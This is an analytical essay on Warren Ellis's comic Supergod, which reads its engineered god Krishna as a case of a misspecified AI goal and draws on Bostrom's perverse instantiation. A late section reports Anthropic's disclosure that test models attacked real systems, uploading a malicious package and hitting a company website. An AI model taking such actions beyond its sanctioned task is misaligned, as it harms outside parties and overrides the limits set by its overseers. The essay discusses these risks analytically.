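# Supergod by Warren Ellis and Garrie Gastonny: an arms race of engineered gods

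## The comic, its makers and how it tells its story

*Supergod* is a five-issue comic book by the British writer Warren Ellis and the artist Garrie Gastonny. The American publisher Avatar Press released it in 2009 and 2010. It depicts an arms race in which the weapons are superhuman beings called supergods. States build them because their rivals do, and none feels able to stop first, though Britain gets its own through an accident.

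A secret British space flight in the 1950s returns with its three astronauts and an alien fungus fused into a single being, Morrigan Lugus, and the other powers start making supergods of their own. India's supergod, Krishna, has a mandate (the standing order that a being exists to carry out) to save the country. He begins by killing about nine in ten of its people, and rival states then send their beings against him. The fighting shatters the Moon, and a supergod from an American contractor's laboratory blows himself up, destroying most of Europe and Asia. Morrigan Lugus outlasts the rest, and its spores grow over a dying planet.

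Two failures drive that plot: an order that leaves out things the people giving it care about, and an arms race that no government will leave. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, fear both. How much the comic can add to that worry depends partly on what Ellis meant by it and on how far readers can trust its narrator.

### Publication and the two earlier series

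VCU Libraries' *Warren Ellis' Supergod* gives the first issue's cover date as October 2009, and the issue reached shops that November. Avatar planned to publish the comic monthly but fell far behind. The fourth issue came out on August 4, 2010 and the fifth on December 2, according to Fandom. A reader commenting on iFanboy's *SUPERGOD #4 (OF 5)* remembered that Avatar had promised the fourth for February. Listings give different release dates for the 128-page collected edition. Some date the paperback to December 2010, the month of the last issue, while Comic Previews' *Supergod TPB Volume 01 (Mature)* gives August 24, 2011, the same month as the hardcover.

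Ellis was by then well known for *Transmetropolitan*, a satire about a journalist in a future city, and for *Planetary*. The critic Chad Nevett, reviewing the first issue for the comics news site CBR, called Gastonny "a relative unknown". Felipe Massafera supplied covers, one of which shows a Superman-like figure on a cross.

*Supergod* is the last of three series about superhumans that Ellis wrote for Avatar. The stories share no characters, but they follow a progression that Ellis described before the launch. He said *Black Summer* was about superhumans who were too human, *No Hero* about superhumans who were inhuman, and *Supergod* about superhumans "who are no longer human at all, but something else". KQED's *Warren Ellis* describes how *Black Summer* opens on a blood-spattered superhero in the Oval Office. He has just killed the president out of moral outrage, a motive anyone can understand.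 In *No Hero*, a drug gives people powers but destroys their bodies, and the young man who volunteers for it turns out to be a sociopath whom the FBI raised to kill the heroes he joins. The beings in *Supergod* are posthuman, descended from humans or modelled on them but no longer human in body or mind. Nevett understood this to mean that such a being "wouldn't have the same concerns" as a person, so it would not think to rescue cats or stop bank robbers but might think to slaughter millions to relieve overpopulation.

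The third series, *Supergod*, also differs from the first two in its art and narration. Juan José Ryp drew the first two, which show events as they happen. Marie points out in *Reading Comics with Alice Marie* that *Supergod* has a single narrator, who describes more than thirty years of events to someone the reader never sees.

### What Ellis said it was about

In an essay that accompanied the launch, Ellis called the comic the story of "what an actual superhuman arms race might be like". The blog Socionaut later called this line the best description of one side of the comic. Ellis argued that people have always made gods with their own hands, and listed fertility figures, brazen idols, huge chalk drawings, myths, and the religions that science fiction writers have invented from nothing. He thought it was not hard to imagine the builders of nuclear weapons and particle accelerators making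 gods too, and presenting the work as superhuman defence or as transhumanism, the project of extending human abilities by technology.

Ellis does not mention AI in that statement of the premise. The technologies he named there are bombs and accelerators, and the impulse he described is religious. In the comic, however, Krishna's mind is an artificial intelligence in a cloned body, and the publicity for the series came even closer to the worry about AI. According to the summary that downthetubes printed with Ellis's announcement, scientists in this world can build messiahs, but nobody thought about how the messiahs would save the world, or whether they would want to. Some readers had made the connection to AI by 2012. In the comments on *Supergod*, a Boing Boing post from that year by the novelist Cory Doctorow, one reader summed up the series as the singularity (the supposed point at which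 technology outruns human control) arriving in the form of "manufactured supreme beings". Another objected that people had more to fear from AI itself, which might produce a next generation "that at best ignores us".

In a 2018 interview, Good Trouble's *The Transmitter*, Ellis said he liked transhumanism for the interesting ideas and stories that come with it. He defined it as "radical tool-use", with shoe soles and spectacles as early examples, but disagreed with its premise that humanity is on the way to something beyond the human: "post-humanism doesn't convince me as an idea." He said this eight years after *Supergod* ended and did not discuss the comic, so the remark cannot prove what he thought in 2009, but it makes it risky to read the comic as a forecast by a man who expected posthuman beings. He also denied that science fiction is a literature of prediction and called it an "early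 warning weather station for culture". He gave *Brave New World* and *1984* as examples, comparing them with tales of sirens that taught sailors to keep clear of dangerous rocks. On that view, a story can serve as a warning even if nothing in it is likely to happen.

### Simon Reddin as a witness

Simon Reddin, a scientist from the British programme, narrates nearly everything in the comic. He sits on some steps near the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with the burnt city around him, and talks over a headset to Tommy, an American counterpart who is recording the call from a bunker. Reddin calls it "an oral history of how we all died", according to Gear Live's *Supergod #1* (2009), and he has to finish before his power runs out. Nobody else speaks in the first issue until its last line. While he talks, the pictures cut away to the launches, laboratories and massacres he describes.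 Comic Book Revolution's *Comic Book Review* compares the effect to a documentary by Ken Burns, if Burns were covered in soot and blood.

Ellis makes it plain that he is a poor witness. He lights a joint as he starts and drinks strong spirits as he talks. According to TV Tropes' *Characters / Supergod*, a fan-written page with a fairly close account of him, the drugs are what keep him functioning at all. At one point he loses his place and starts describing a fight that either belongs later in the story or never took place, then returns to what he believes happened.

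Reddin also worships Morrigan Lugus, one of the beings in his story. It gives off spores that put people near it into a religious and sexual ecstasy, and he worked in its company. He admits that he lost his job because of his reverence for it, and after finishing his story he strips and goes to the Thames to give himself up to it. Readers therefore have no good way to separate his judgement of the being from its effect on his brain. He also has a reason to excuse his own actions, because he had argued for letting Morrigan Lugus out of its underground chamber in the hope that it would persuade Krishna to stop.

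Reddin's opinion of the being changes with his circumstances. At first, according to TV Tropes, he believes that the three astronauts survive somewhere inside it and will protect their country. By the end he suspects that they want revenge on the people who used them for an experiment. Both are guesses, because he cannot know what the being thinks. This Cage Is Worms' *A Quick Bit on Ellis' Supergod* (2012) describes the superhumans as "absolutely opaque to the narrator character and the reader", and Reddin is also guessing when he explains why Krishna or the others act as they do.

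Reddin describes events inside foreign laboratories and on distant battlefields in great detail, usually remarking that "we" had known about them. Borzelli, in *Brandon Borzelli's Geek Goggle Reviews*, complained that the comic never makes the source of this knowledge clear, and wondered whether Reddin was "just adding what he wants to believe". Tommy can do little to check Reddin's account. He seems not to have heard of Dajjal, the supergod that destroys Europe and Asia, although it was an American project.

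Dajjal himself provides a curious exception. He can see time, and in his first scene he hears Reddin's narration from the future and corrects it. If the pictures did no more than illustrate Reddin's talk, that correction could not be there, so some panels must show things he is not the source of. (Unless Reddin, several drinks in, has invented his own heckler.)

Shelf Abuse's *Supergod #1 Review* calls Reddin "a transparent outlet for Ellis's own opinions and ideas". There is good evidence for that, since Reddin's main thesis, that people are driven to make gods and kneel to them, is also the thesis of the launch essay. But Ellis seems to have given his own opinion to a man whose facts are doubtful. It is reasonable to accept the large public events, such as the killing in India and the ruin of London, because the drawings show them at length and Reddin is sitting in some of the rubble. The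 beings' motives are his conjecture, as is the claim that a need to worship, rather than ordinary military rivalry, started the race, and it is awkward that Morrigan Lugus makes a speech supporting that claim.

### Precedents

Reviewers readily linked *Supergod* to earlier comics. Two months before the first issue appeared, Johnston (2009), in *Preview Of SuperGod By Warren Ellis And Garrie Gastonny*, named *Watchmen* and *Marvelman* among its predecessors. On the day of release, he wrote in Bleeding Cool's *Supergod Day* that the story begins with *Miracleman* #15 and works its way back. *Miracleman* is the later title of *Marvelman*, which Alan Moore rewrote in the 1980s as the story of a secret British superhuman programme. In issue #15, one of the programme's superhumans devastates London. A commenter on Boing Boing called *Supergod* "basically a What If scenario" in which other countries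 make Miraclemen as well.

In *Watchmen*, by Moore and the artist Dave Gibbons, a laboratory accident makes Dr. Manhattan, a watchmaker's son, nearly all-powerful. He shares his memories and thoughts with the reader at length. This Cage Is Worms reads *Supergod* as a direct response to *Watchmen*, because Ellis's beings have no such history and come out of "cold calculation".

Johnston also saw a good deal of Roger Zelazny in the comic, especially *Lord of Light*, a 1960s novel about people who use technology to make themselves the gods of the Hindu pantheon. Unlike the gods in *Supergod*, Zelazny's keep human ambitions and grudges. Another Boing Boing commenter thought of Hayao Miyazaki's manga *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, in which artificial God-Soldiers burn the world and a fungus grows over what remains. He felt that Ellis had taken the pathos out.

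### Reception

Few critics have written about *Supergod* at length. Most responses are short reviews, blog posts and readers' comments, and many are favourable. Doctorow called the comic "magnificently grim and horrifying" and found its monsters "lovely and even sometimes sweet". Shelf Abuse gave the first issue nine out of ten and said the series might become "an enduring classic".

Nevett wrote that the first issue "is about ideas, not characters", and that a reader's enjoyment would depend on an interest in those ideas. A year later, in CBR's *Supergod #5*, he judged that the series "never completely comes together as a narrative" and that its last page haunts the intellect more than the emotions. He still called it brilliant as an argument about how something that is not human might think, and ranked it as the most thought-provoking of the three Avatar books. He also counted the untidiness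 in its favour, since real events do not hold together neatly either. Borzelli put it some distance behind the other two because its dependence on one man's narration kept him from losing himself in the story. The newspaper The Comet similarly objected that a historical document with no ordinary person's view of events leaves its reader detached from the slaughter. One reader on iFanboy felt that the past tense removed the stakes, because everything had already happened.

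Several reviewers wanted a longer comic. Children of the Blazing Fist's *Science & Religion Make Sweet Sweet Love* (2011) called for eight or ten issues, with fuller accounts of each god and a less hurried ending. Socionaut thought it might have been a classic at twice the length, and That Comic Book Blog's *Supergod* (2013) also called for double. The complaint has some merit, because five issues have to cover half a century of secret programmes in at least six countries, and most of the beings get only a few pages before they fight. Reddin often has only a remark in which to explain what the makers expected and how they instructed these beings.

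The reviewers disagree about the comic's treatment of religion. No Flying No Tights (2012), a site run by librarians, found depth just below the story's surface and admired a scene in which one of the beings, musing on the brain chemistry of belief, tells its human listeners, "I am your stash." Children of the Blazing Fist called a speech by Morrigan Lugus the best summary of organised religion its reviewer had ever read. That Comic Book Blog thought the book "nowhere near weighty enough" for such a theme and preferred the fights. Borzelli found no real religious basis for the gods and called the contest "nothing more than a Frankenstein race". A reader signing as isalazar (2010) similarly wrote, in *Missed Opportunities from a Great Concept*, that the story resembles the creation of the nuclear bomb more than the creation of gods. Both meant this as a criticism, but it matters less to a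 reader interested in the arms race, because the rivalry between the states would drive most of the plot even without any worship.

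## How Krishna's order to save India becomes mass killing

Rivalry between states starts the supergod programmes, but the catastrophe begins inside India, when Krishna does roughly what its makers told it to do. Jesse Walker, a reader on Goodreads, wrote that Krishna "goes horribly, horribly right", while people's other attempts to make gods go horribly wrong.

### What India builds and what it tells him

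Indian scientists grow Krishna's body by cloning, and it comes out blue. They call the colour a flaw in the process, but Reddin does not believe them (the Hindu god is also blue). Mike Tells It Straight's *Supergod Hardcover Review* (2011) describes the AI inside it as "a supercomputer built within cloned flesh". Zedsdead, another Goodreads reader, gives the fullest account of the hardware, explaining that the AI uses tailored bacteria that excrete metal to make new equipment for its human "mount". TV Tropes lists molecular nanomachines instead, but in both accounts Krishna can add to himself without going back to the laboratory.

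Readers disagree about how clever the AI is. TV Tropes calls it a "super-genius", while Zedsdead calls it an idiot savant. Both could be right, since a mind might be brilliant at finding ways to reach a goal but very simple in choosing its goals. Zedsdead describes Krishna's power as shaping and creating lifeless matter, but he also regularly throws bees at people and turns Pakistan's nuclear missiles round in flight, which that description doesn't quite cover. Reddin says Krishna talked a good deal when his makers first switched him on, but he never speaks on the page, so readers have to guess his reasons.

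Krishna's mandate seems to be very short, and reviewers word it differently. Most have "save India". No Flying No Tights gives his sole directive as "Protect India", and This Cage Is Worms adds a new golden age for the country. Grovel says he was programmed to use Hindu beliefs to improve the world for the Indian nation, so he tears everything down to let a reincarnated world flourish. An order to protect a country suggests keeping what is already there, while an order to bring a golden age gives much more licence to destroy it first. In Grovel's version the destruction is nearly part of the instruction, and the makers' mistake would be a different one. No other reviewer describes the order that way, so "save India" is the safer version to reason from. None of these versions explicitly requires that the Indians now living survive.

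### How he ranks India's problems

The first issue presents India as overpopulated, with too little clean water and terrible sanitation. According to Eco-Comics, a blog that applies economics to comics, Ellis has a thousand Indian children a day dying of sickness linked to the Ganges. The blog compared this with a World Health Organization fact sheet that attributed about 456,000 Indian deaths in 2002 to diarrhoeal disease, or some 1,250 a day across all ages and the whole country. A thousand children a day from one river therefore looks high for 2002, though Ellis seems to mean the 1990s, when conditions were worse. The blog's other figures support his depiction of poor sanitation. A 2003 government report found that India treated only about 30% of its waste water, and in 2006 only 18% of rural people had improved sanitation.

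Overpopulation is the weaker half of the diagnosis. India's National Family Health Survey found 3.4 births per woman in 1992–93, 2.7 in 2005–06 and 2.0 in 2019–21, just below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population level in the long run. The population is still growing because so many Indians are young, but the growth that alarms Krishna's makers was already slowing when Ellis wrote. Sanitation has improved too. In the latest survey, about 70% of people lived in households with an improved toilet of their own. The blog Eco-Comics attributes the earlier poor sanitation to weak local governments, which took over water and sewage after the economic reforms of the 1990s without the money to run them. It also questions why a country in that position was paying for a supergod.

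Krishna's first priority is reducing India's population. No Flying No Tights interprets this as dealing with the greatest threat to the country, and Gear Live reports that he acts to "take the pressure off the population". Redfox5, on Goodreads, thought he made the most sense of all the gods because he removes the causes of India's pollution, which are people. This helps explain why he puts population first. Sewers would address only sewage and farms only hunger, but killing people reduces both, as well as crowding, and Krishna can do it immediately.

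Krishna burns most of the buildings and kills most of the people, and blazing heads float down the Ganges. Several reviewers put the death toll at 90%, which would be more than a billion people based on India's 2011 census count of about 1.2 billion. Krishna then raises vast structures that clean the land and air and house the survivors. The new country is well under way by the time the last of his enemies reaches him.

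### The order as a score

AI researchers would call Krishna's mandate a misspecified goal, an instruction that leaves out something the people who gave it care about, so that carrying it out can harm them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an extreme form of this failure "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* quotes that definition and asks what "intention" means in it. The question also applies to Krishna's makers, who may never have agreed on what a saved India would look like. But people who are vague about what they want can still be sure of some things they do not want, and no Indian official intended Krishna to commit mass killing.

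A small calculation with invented figures shows how the order goes wrong. Suppose Krishna's makers turn "save India" into three measures, pollution, crowding and hunger, each scored from 0 to 100 and each at 100 on the day he wakes. His score is 300 minus their sum, so he starts at zero. Suppose also that each measure falls in proportion to the population.

| Course of action | Pollution | Crowding | Hunger | Score |
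|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Build sewers, farms and housing | 30 | 80 | 10 | 180 |
| Kill nine in ten | 10 | 10 | 10 | 270 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

Mass killing serves this goal better than sewers do, even without malice. Killing everyone would serve it better still, which suggests that Krishna's real goal is a little more complex. He stops after killing nine in ten people and builds homes for the rest, so he must place some value on the survivors. Perhaps he cares how well the average Indian lives but not how many Indians there are.

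Forbidding Krishna to kill would not be enough. He could still drive nine in ten Indians over the border, which also scores 270, or sterilise the population and wait. He could withhold medicine and let people die of disease or, if his makers measure hunger by asking people, drug them so that they no longer feel hungry. A strict ban on causing death would also rule out some things his makers want, such as dams, because building one risks killing someone.

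Bostrom gives a similar example, which John Danaher explains for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses people's faces into grins. When they forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they ask for happiness instead, it puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leaves the current on.

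The makers could instead give Krishna credit for people who are alive. Suppose the living population also starts at 100 and each point of it adds *w* to his score. Building sewers now earns 180 + 100*w*, killing nine in ten earns 270 + 10*w*, and killing everyone still earns 300. Building sewers scores higher than either massacre once *w* is above 1.2. But if *w* is above 1.8, he does better by doubling the population and leaving all three measures at their worst, which earns 200*w*. The makers would have to foresee the doubling and set *w* within the narrow range between 1.2 and 1.8 before they switched him on.

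Krishna's competence makes all this worse, because a weaker Krishna with the same order might have done little harm. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on such failures, points out that they presuppose enough success to produce an agent of unprecedented ability, and that nobody gets a second try.

### Whether he would have known what they meant

Many people expect a being this clever to understand the order, and Bostrom agreed that it would. In the smile example, the AI knows what the programmers meant, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they meant. A good tax adviser likewise knows what parliament intended by a law and looks for the loophole anyway. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a principle Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis.

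*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay attacking such scenarios, mockingly calls one of them the "Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip", in which a benevolent machine forces everyone onto a drip to make them happy. It seems odd for a mind able to outwit all of humanity to treat a slip in its own programming as binding, but only if we assume the machine wants its programming to match its makers' wishes. Somebody would have to build that want into it. Krishna may know exactly what his makers had in mind. Ellis gives the reader no way to tell, but knowing would not in itself have led Krishna to spare the people in the river.

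A stronger and more recent objection is that Krishna has dated badly as a portrait of how a machine misreads a sentence. When Bostrom wrote, nobody knew how to put an idea like happiness into computer code, so it was natural to imagine a machine using a crude substitute. Language models have since learned such ideas from enormous amounts of human writing. A model asked how to save India will suggest sewage treatment and schools, and it will refuse to help with a massacre.

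AI models can still follow a task past limits that the people who set it took for granted. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs for such cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player looks for weaknesses in a practice system, and a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the practice system connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

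The models had an important excuse. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains, so the models misunderstood their situation. But when Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. The company called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercise, hid nothing, and in some cases tried to stop the task, which Krishna does not do.

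The comparison with Krishna is limited, because the models had been told to attack something and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the case shows that a model can understand its instructions and still risk harm. Mythos 5 saw signs that it might hurt someone outside the exercise and gave them too little weight against finishing. That is closer to Krishna's fault than a misunderstanding would be.

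### Whether Krishna was right

Some readers think Krishna did what his makers asked and that the result was worth having. TV Tropes lists him under "The Extremist Was Right", though the entry also calls the genocide probably unforgivable. The case for him depends on the testimony of two supergods.

Jerry Craven, the American cyborg, arrives with orders to kill Krishna. He finds the rebuilt country like Heaven and, according to Comic Vine, sees nothing wrong with what Krishna has done. His opinion carries some weight because he is the one supergod who treats people with compassion. But his idea of Heaven comes from a fake small town under the Sonoran desert, where the American government has kept him for years and told him that he was in Heaven.

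Dajjal can see possible futures. After Craven makes peace with Krishna, Dajjal pronounces all but one of the futures still open "so boring that I cannot bear to live through them". He then blows himself up, killing Craven and Krishna. Readers take the boredom to mean utopia, but it might equally mean a world in which Krishna decides everything and nothing much happens again. Dajjal, by his own description a witness "without sanity", complains that the future will be dull and never says that the people in it are happy. Comic Vine reports Reddin's theory that Dajjal likes to explore doomed futures because they are simple, with fewer branches as humanity nears extinction. That is hard to reconcile with his dread of boring ones.

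Even if the utopia is real, someone who judges acts only by their results could argue that enough happy generations might outweigh a billion deaths only after also counting the children and grandchildren the dead would have had. They would also have to compare Krishna's India with the best India he could have made, rather than with the old one. He can create matter at will and put up buildings that clean the air and soil, and nothing in the story explains why he could not have built them first and housed everyone without killing anyone. Crowding would have taken longer to ease, but real Indian families cut their average number of births by about two-fifths in under thirty years.

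## How the other states lose control of their beings and the world ends

The race starts about half a century before India's Krishna wakes, with a British experiment that nobody intended as a weapon. Britain builds a rocket from the notes of Wernher von Braun, the German engineer behind the V-2 missile, and sends up three astronauts to learn what space does to the human body. They have little shielding against radiation, and they come back as Morrigan Lugus, a giant with three faces. Once Britain has Morrigan Lugus, the other developed countries start their own programmes.

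### How each state means to control its being

Lugus has no mandate, because Britain never planned to have it. Scientists keep it underground, sitting on a chair, and study it. Its spores destroy their lungs and make them worship it. According to TV Tropes, the first researchers died after hundreds of growths shaped like human heads sprouted inside them and their lungs began talking to them. Their successors take antifungal drugs and live longer, but Reddin, at least, still worships it. He says that sending it into battle seemed sacrilegious. Britain therefore gets its advice about Lugus from people whose judgement the spores have already damaged.

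Jerry Craven, a US Air Force pilot, dies in a crash. In 1974 American engineers rebuild him as a cyborg, but they cannot or do not reproduce a human nervous system. Craven feels so little that he concludes he is dead and starts peeling off his face. In response, the government keeps him in the false heaven under the desert. To explain his missions, his handlers tell him that scientists have learned to contact Heaven and borrow him for work on Earth. Borzelli describes him as "a caged tiger" who depends for security and stability on the creators who lie to him. The arrangement lasts for decades, but it depends on Craven never seeing another place that looks like Heaven.

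Craven does at least one job for his handlers in that time. In Grenada, he punches the head off the Soviet Union's first attempt at a supergod, a dead cosmonaut rebuilt as a much larger cyborg. Russia later builds Perun, a more advanced machine, from the remains. Perun has a small part in the story, and he seems to fail through weakness rather than disobedience.

Iran's scientists create Malak al-Maut, the Angel of Death, without free will. They intend him to have a direct connection to God so that he will do only what God wants. This leaves nobody in control if God sends no instructions. Malak babbles constantly, and Reddin says this drove the team to "atheism, despair, and suicide". Malak also takes apart the atoms of whatever he looks at. According to Reddin, he could not work a door handle, so when he decides to leave his underground laboratory, he dissolves it along with most of Tehran.

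China's Maitreya begins as a man. Scientists wire microscopes that can show single atoms into his visual cortex, then force him to meditate on his own body until he can see its particles appear and vanish. This gives him the power to reshape flesh. When his commanders order him to kill political prisoners, he frees them and turns his power on the people who gave the order, moulding his first victims into a cannon and a living space probe. Borzelli took this as typical of the comic, in which artificial minds tend to think for themselves instead of following orders. The rebellion is odd, though, because for a moment Maitreya looks like the most decent being in the story.

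Dajjal's makers want a weapon for use in Iraq that can see the future. Accounts differ over who made him. TV Tropes credits the American military, and Comic Vine describes him leaving an American base in the Middle East, while other synopses say a private contractor developed him in secret. *The Aesthetics of the Machine-God* (Kapcár, 2022), a study of technological gods in fiction, gives his origin as "Iraq/USA". These accounts could all be true if a contractor did the work for the military, and a secret contract would help explain why Tommy has never heard of him.

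The phrase "without sanity" has a fairly exact meaning here, as Comic Vine explains sanity as the best possible set of reactions to the structure of the world a mind perceives. Dajjal perceives the past, the present and every possible future together, so reactions that suit people are no use to him. The Americans seem to have tried to steer him with a rule that he follow the timelines with the most paths still open. A future in which an enemy soon destroys him should have few such paths, so the rule ought to keep him alive without anyone having to list the dangers. But Dajjal's sight is focused on events that do not depend on his own actions. He may see plenty of open paths continuing after his own death, in which case the rule gives him no reason to avoid dying. The comic presents the rule only as a hypothesis, but it would explain how a machine designed to survive could end up killing itself.

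At least one other being appears, but only briefly. Gear Live mentions a Somali being made from the revived head of Haile Selassie on a robot body. Selassie is a strange choice for Somalia, since he was emperor of Ethiopia.

### From Pakistan's missiles to the spores

Pakistan acts first. Alarmed by the slaughter across the border, its government fires its whole nuclear arsenal in the hope of destroying Krishna. He sends the missiles back, and they obliterate Pakistan. Despite the danger of attacking him, other governments conclude that they need something stronger than missiles, and they mobilise their supergods.

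Britain intends its contribution to be peaceful. Reddin argues for letting Lugus out on the grounds that Krishna does not value human life and so will not listen to humans, but might listen to another higher being. The government agrees because it has no other way to stop Krishna. The argument isn't stupid, but it assumes that Lugus wants what Britain wants, and the evidence for that comes from a man who prays to it. Borzelli, who had read only as far as the third issue, expected the plan to "backfire badly". Krishna goes on fighting, and Lugus is now outside the chamber that had contained its spores.

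The other beings converge on Mumbai. Russia expects Perun to win or at least do damage, but he dies easily. Malak comes next, though no state is really sending him, because his makers are dead or mad and most of their capital is gone. Reddin guesses that Malak sees Krishna as a rival. Krishna defeats him, and he hurtles into space, where he panics and lets his destructive field spread as far as it will go. The field tears through the Moon, and the pieces fall on the Earth.

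Maitreya arrives riding a flying, squid-like monster that he has made out of living people. No Flying No Tights says he merged every person in China, but CBR quotes Reddin as saying that nobody could estimate the number without crying or throwing up. Reddin's remark suggests that Maitreya didn't use everyone, since the estimate would then just be China's population. Krishna beats Maitreya too, and turns him into a robe.

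Only Craven is left. The Americans expect him to carry out his orders, though he might have failed because his technology is thirty years out of date. He offers to live in peace instead, perhaps because the new India looks like the Heaven his handlers invented to keep him obedient. TV Tropes offers a more generous explanation, that he alone understands that fighting Krishna will only kill more civilians. Either way, his makers lose control of him, and for a short time that looks like the best thing that has happened in the war.

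Dajjal, meanwhile, has gone to India after announcing that every timeline now bends towards it. He rejects the peaceful futures as boring and opens the power source in his chest. The explosion kills Krishna and Craven and ends the rebuilding of India. Comic Vine says it annihilates India, China, Russia and most of Europe and kills more than a billion people. No Flying No Tights says it destroys "all of continental Eurasia", while other summaries say most of Asia and Europe. At least part of Britain is left standing, since Reddin can still sit on steps in a burnt London.

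The two largest claims about the dead are hard to reconcile. If Maitreya had already used up everyone in China, the other places on Comic Vine's list would have held fewer than a billion people in total. It seems more likely that he took a very large number of Chinese people and that Dajjal killed the rest.

Lugus survives, and its spores spread over what remains. By the time Reddin tells his story they have reached the whole planet.

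### Who caused which deaths

Krishna kills more than a billion people, but most of humanity dies from something else.

| Deaths | Immediate cause | Krishna's part |
|---|---|---|
| About nine in ten Indians | Krishna carrying out his mandate | He kills them |
| The people of Pakistan | Pakistan's own missiles | He turns the missiles back |
| Most of Tehran | Malak leaving his laboratory | None directly |
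| The people in Maitreya's monster | Maitreya making a weapon | He is its target |
| People under the falling Moon | Malak's field after his defeat | He defeats Malak |
| Most of Asia and Europe | Dajjal blowing himself up | He is a victim |
| Those who are left | Lugus's spores | His killings prompt Lugus's release |

Going by real population figures, India's toll would be about 1.1 billion, and Pakistan had roughly 180 million people in 2010. Even if Krishna is blamed for all the deaths in both countries, the total is just under 1.3 billion out of a world population of about 6.9 billion. Roughly four in five people would still have been alive while Krishna was building houses.

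Attempts to stop Krishna account for many of the later deaths. The Moon would still be whole if Malak had stayed away, and TV Tropes lists that disaster as one that people could have avoided by leaving Krishna alone. Maitreya's monster and the release of Lugus were also attempts to stop him, though only the release of Lugus was supposed to save lives. Dajjal explodes out of boredom after the fighting has stopped, not to protect anyone from Krishna. Those deaths result from the arms race more generally, because nobody would have built Dajjal without it.

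This doesn't prove that the other states should have done nothing. Krishna destroys only one foreign country, which had fired on him first, and his mandate to save India gives him no obvious reason to attack a distant country such as Brazil. India's neighbours had more cause to worry. Some of India's great rivers rise in Tibet, and smoke crosses borders, so a being that removes the causes of India's pollution might not have stopped at the frontier. A government in Beijing or Dhaka could reasonably have been frightened, but fear was a poor reason to send Maitreya.

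### Fear of rivals or the need for gods

The comic offers two explanations for why states built their gods. Much of the plot suggests that they feared each other. Comic Book Revolution, reviewing the first two issues, called paranoia "the psychological fuel for an arms race of intelligent weapons". A reader on Boing Boing thought that the "Spy vs. Spy reasoning" of the government agencies, each escalating in response to the last move, made the story believable. (*Spy vs. Spy* is a *Mad* magazine cartoon in which two agents endlessly booby-trap each other.) Fear explains why the programmes follow Britain's discovery, and why Russia tries again after Craven wrecks its first cyborg.

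When Reddin finally finds the courage to question Lugus, it gives a long speech that supports his rival explanation, that humans have a compulsion to make gods. According to Lugus, early humans invented gods because shared belief helped them cooperate. Belief also releases pleasurable chemicals in the brain, so people keep looking for something that will supply them, and they build it once they have the technology. This is what Lugus means by "I am your stash", and the joke is close to literal because its spores carry what Reddin calls a 4-phosphorylated indole, which fits psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms.

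If Lugus's spores can make anybody kneel, the scientists' kneeling is weak evidence for Reddin's claim that people need gods. The other laboratories offer little support either. Iran's team, the most openly religious, loses its faith, and China's commanders treat the future Buddha as an executioner.

Kapcár points out that each country names and designs its being according to its own religious traditions. Perun was the Slavic god of thunder, and Morrigan and Lugus were Celtic deities, both associated with threes. But the names don't show that the states worship these beings, since states often name weapons after gods without worshipping them. The United States has had missiles called Thor and Poseidon, and India has one called Agni, after the Hindu god of fire. Dajjal's name is even weaker evidence of worship, since his makers named him after the false messiah of Islamic tradition, and Reddin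 asks Tommy where their brains were.

Reviewers also disagreed about whether the beings were built for worship or as weapons. Shelf Abuse read the first issue as a story of "men building gods" more than of nations forging weapons, and Mike Tells It Straight accepted the urge to worship as the root of the disaster. Borzelli concluded from the same speech by Lugus that, although the characters talk about gods, "they all really just wanted powerful weapons". The Comet thought the projects began with good intentions that soldiers and politicians soon corrupted. Borzelli had noticed a similar change in the second issue, where governments that began with worship or research start to want power. He added that the most violent beings so far were the ones whose makers had not intended them for war. This is true of Krishna and Malak, but Maitreya and Dajjal later break the pattern.

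Fear is the stronger explanation for why so many states joined the arms race and why none stopped, but Reddin's theory better explains what they asked for. A government that only wanted to deter its neighbours could have built a bigger bomb and kept it in a silo. India asked for a saviour and Iran asked for an angel, and both gave their beings decisions that no sensible army would leave to a weapon.

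TV Tropes goes further than Reddin and says that Lugus planned everything, from the arms race to the death of all life, so that its spores would have dead matter to feed on. This is a reader's inference. Lugus certainly gains from the disaster and gloats about human weakness, but it would have had to foresee an Indian programming mistake and Dajjal's boredom from its chair under Britain. The motive is also doubtful. Reddin says that fungi grow only on dead things, but many real fungi live on living hosts, and this one had been growing in the lungs of living scientists since the 1950s. It is easier to believe only that Lugus had years to work on Reddin's brain, and that Reddin got it released.

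### How alien the minds are

Many critics think the main point of the comic is that nobody can understand these beings. Comic Book Revolution says their psychology is so foreign that people "could only observe their actions and comment". Nevett writes in his CBR review of the last issue that if anything they do seems to come from nowhere, "that's the point". Borzelli was less happy with the alliances and quarrels in the finale, which he found random, and wondered why countries that programmed these creatures had not taught them to tell friend from foe.

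Krishna does not fit this reading very well. This Cage Is Worms states his mission and then says that the destruction has a purpose "outside of the human range of understanding". But the mission is the purpose, and people can easily understand it. Kapcár more accurately describes the beings as goal-driven, following "a strict logic", and blind to human suffering. People could not predict Krishna's method, however. Even his makers, who knew his goal better than anyone, did not foresee the massacre, which suggests that knowing what a mind wants is much less useful than it sounds if the mind can find methods you never thought of.

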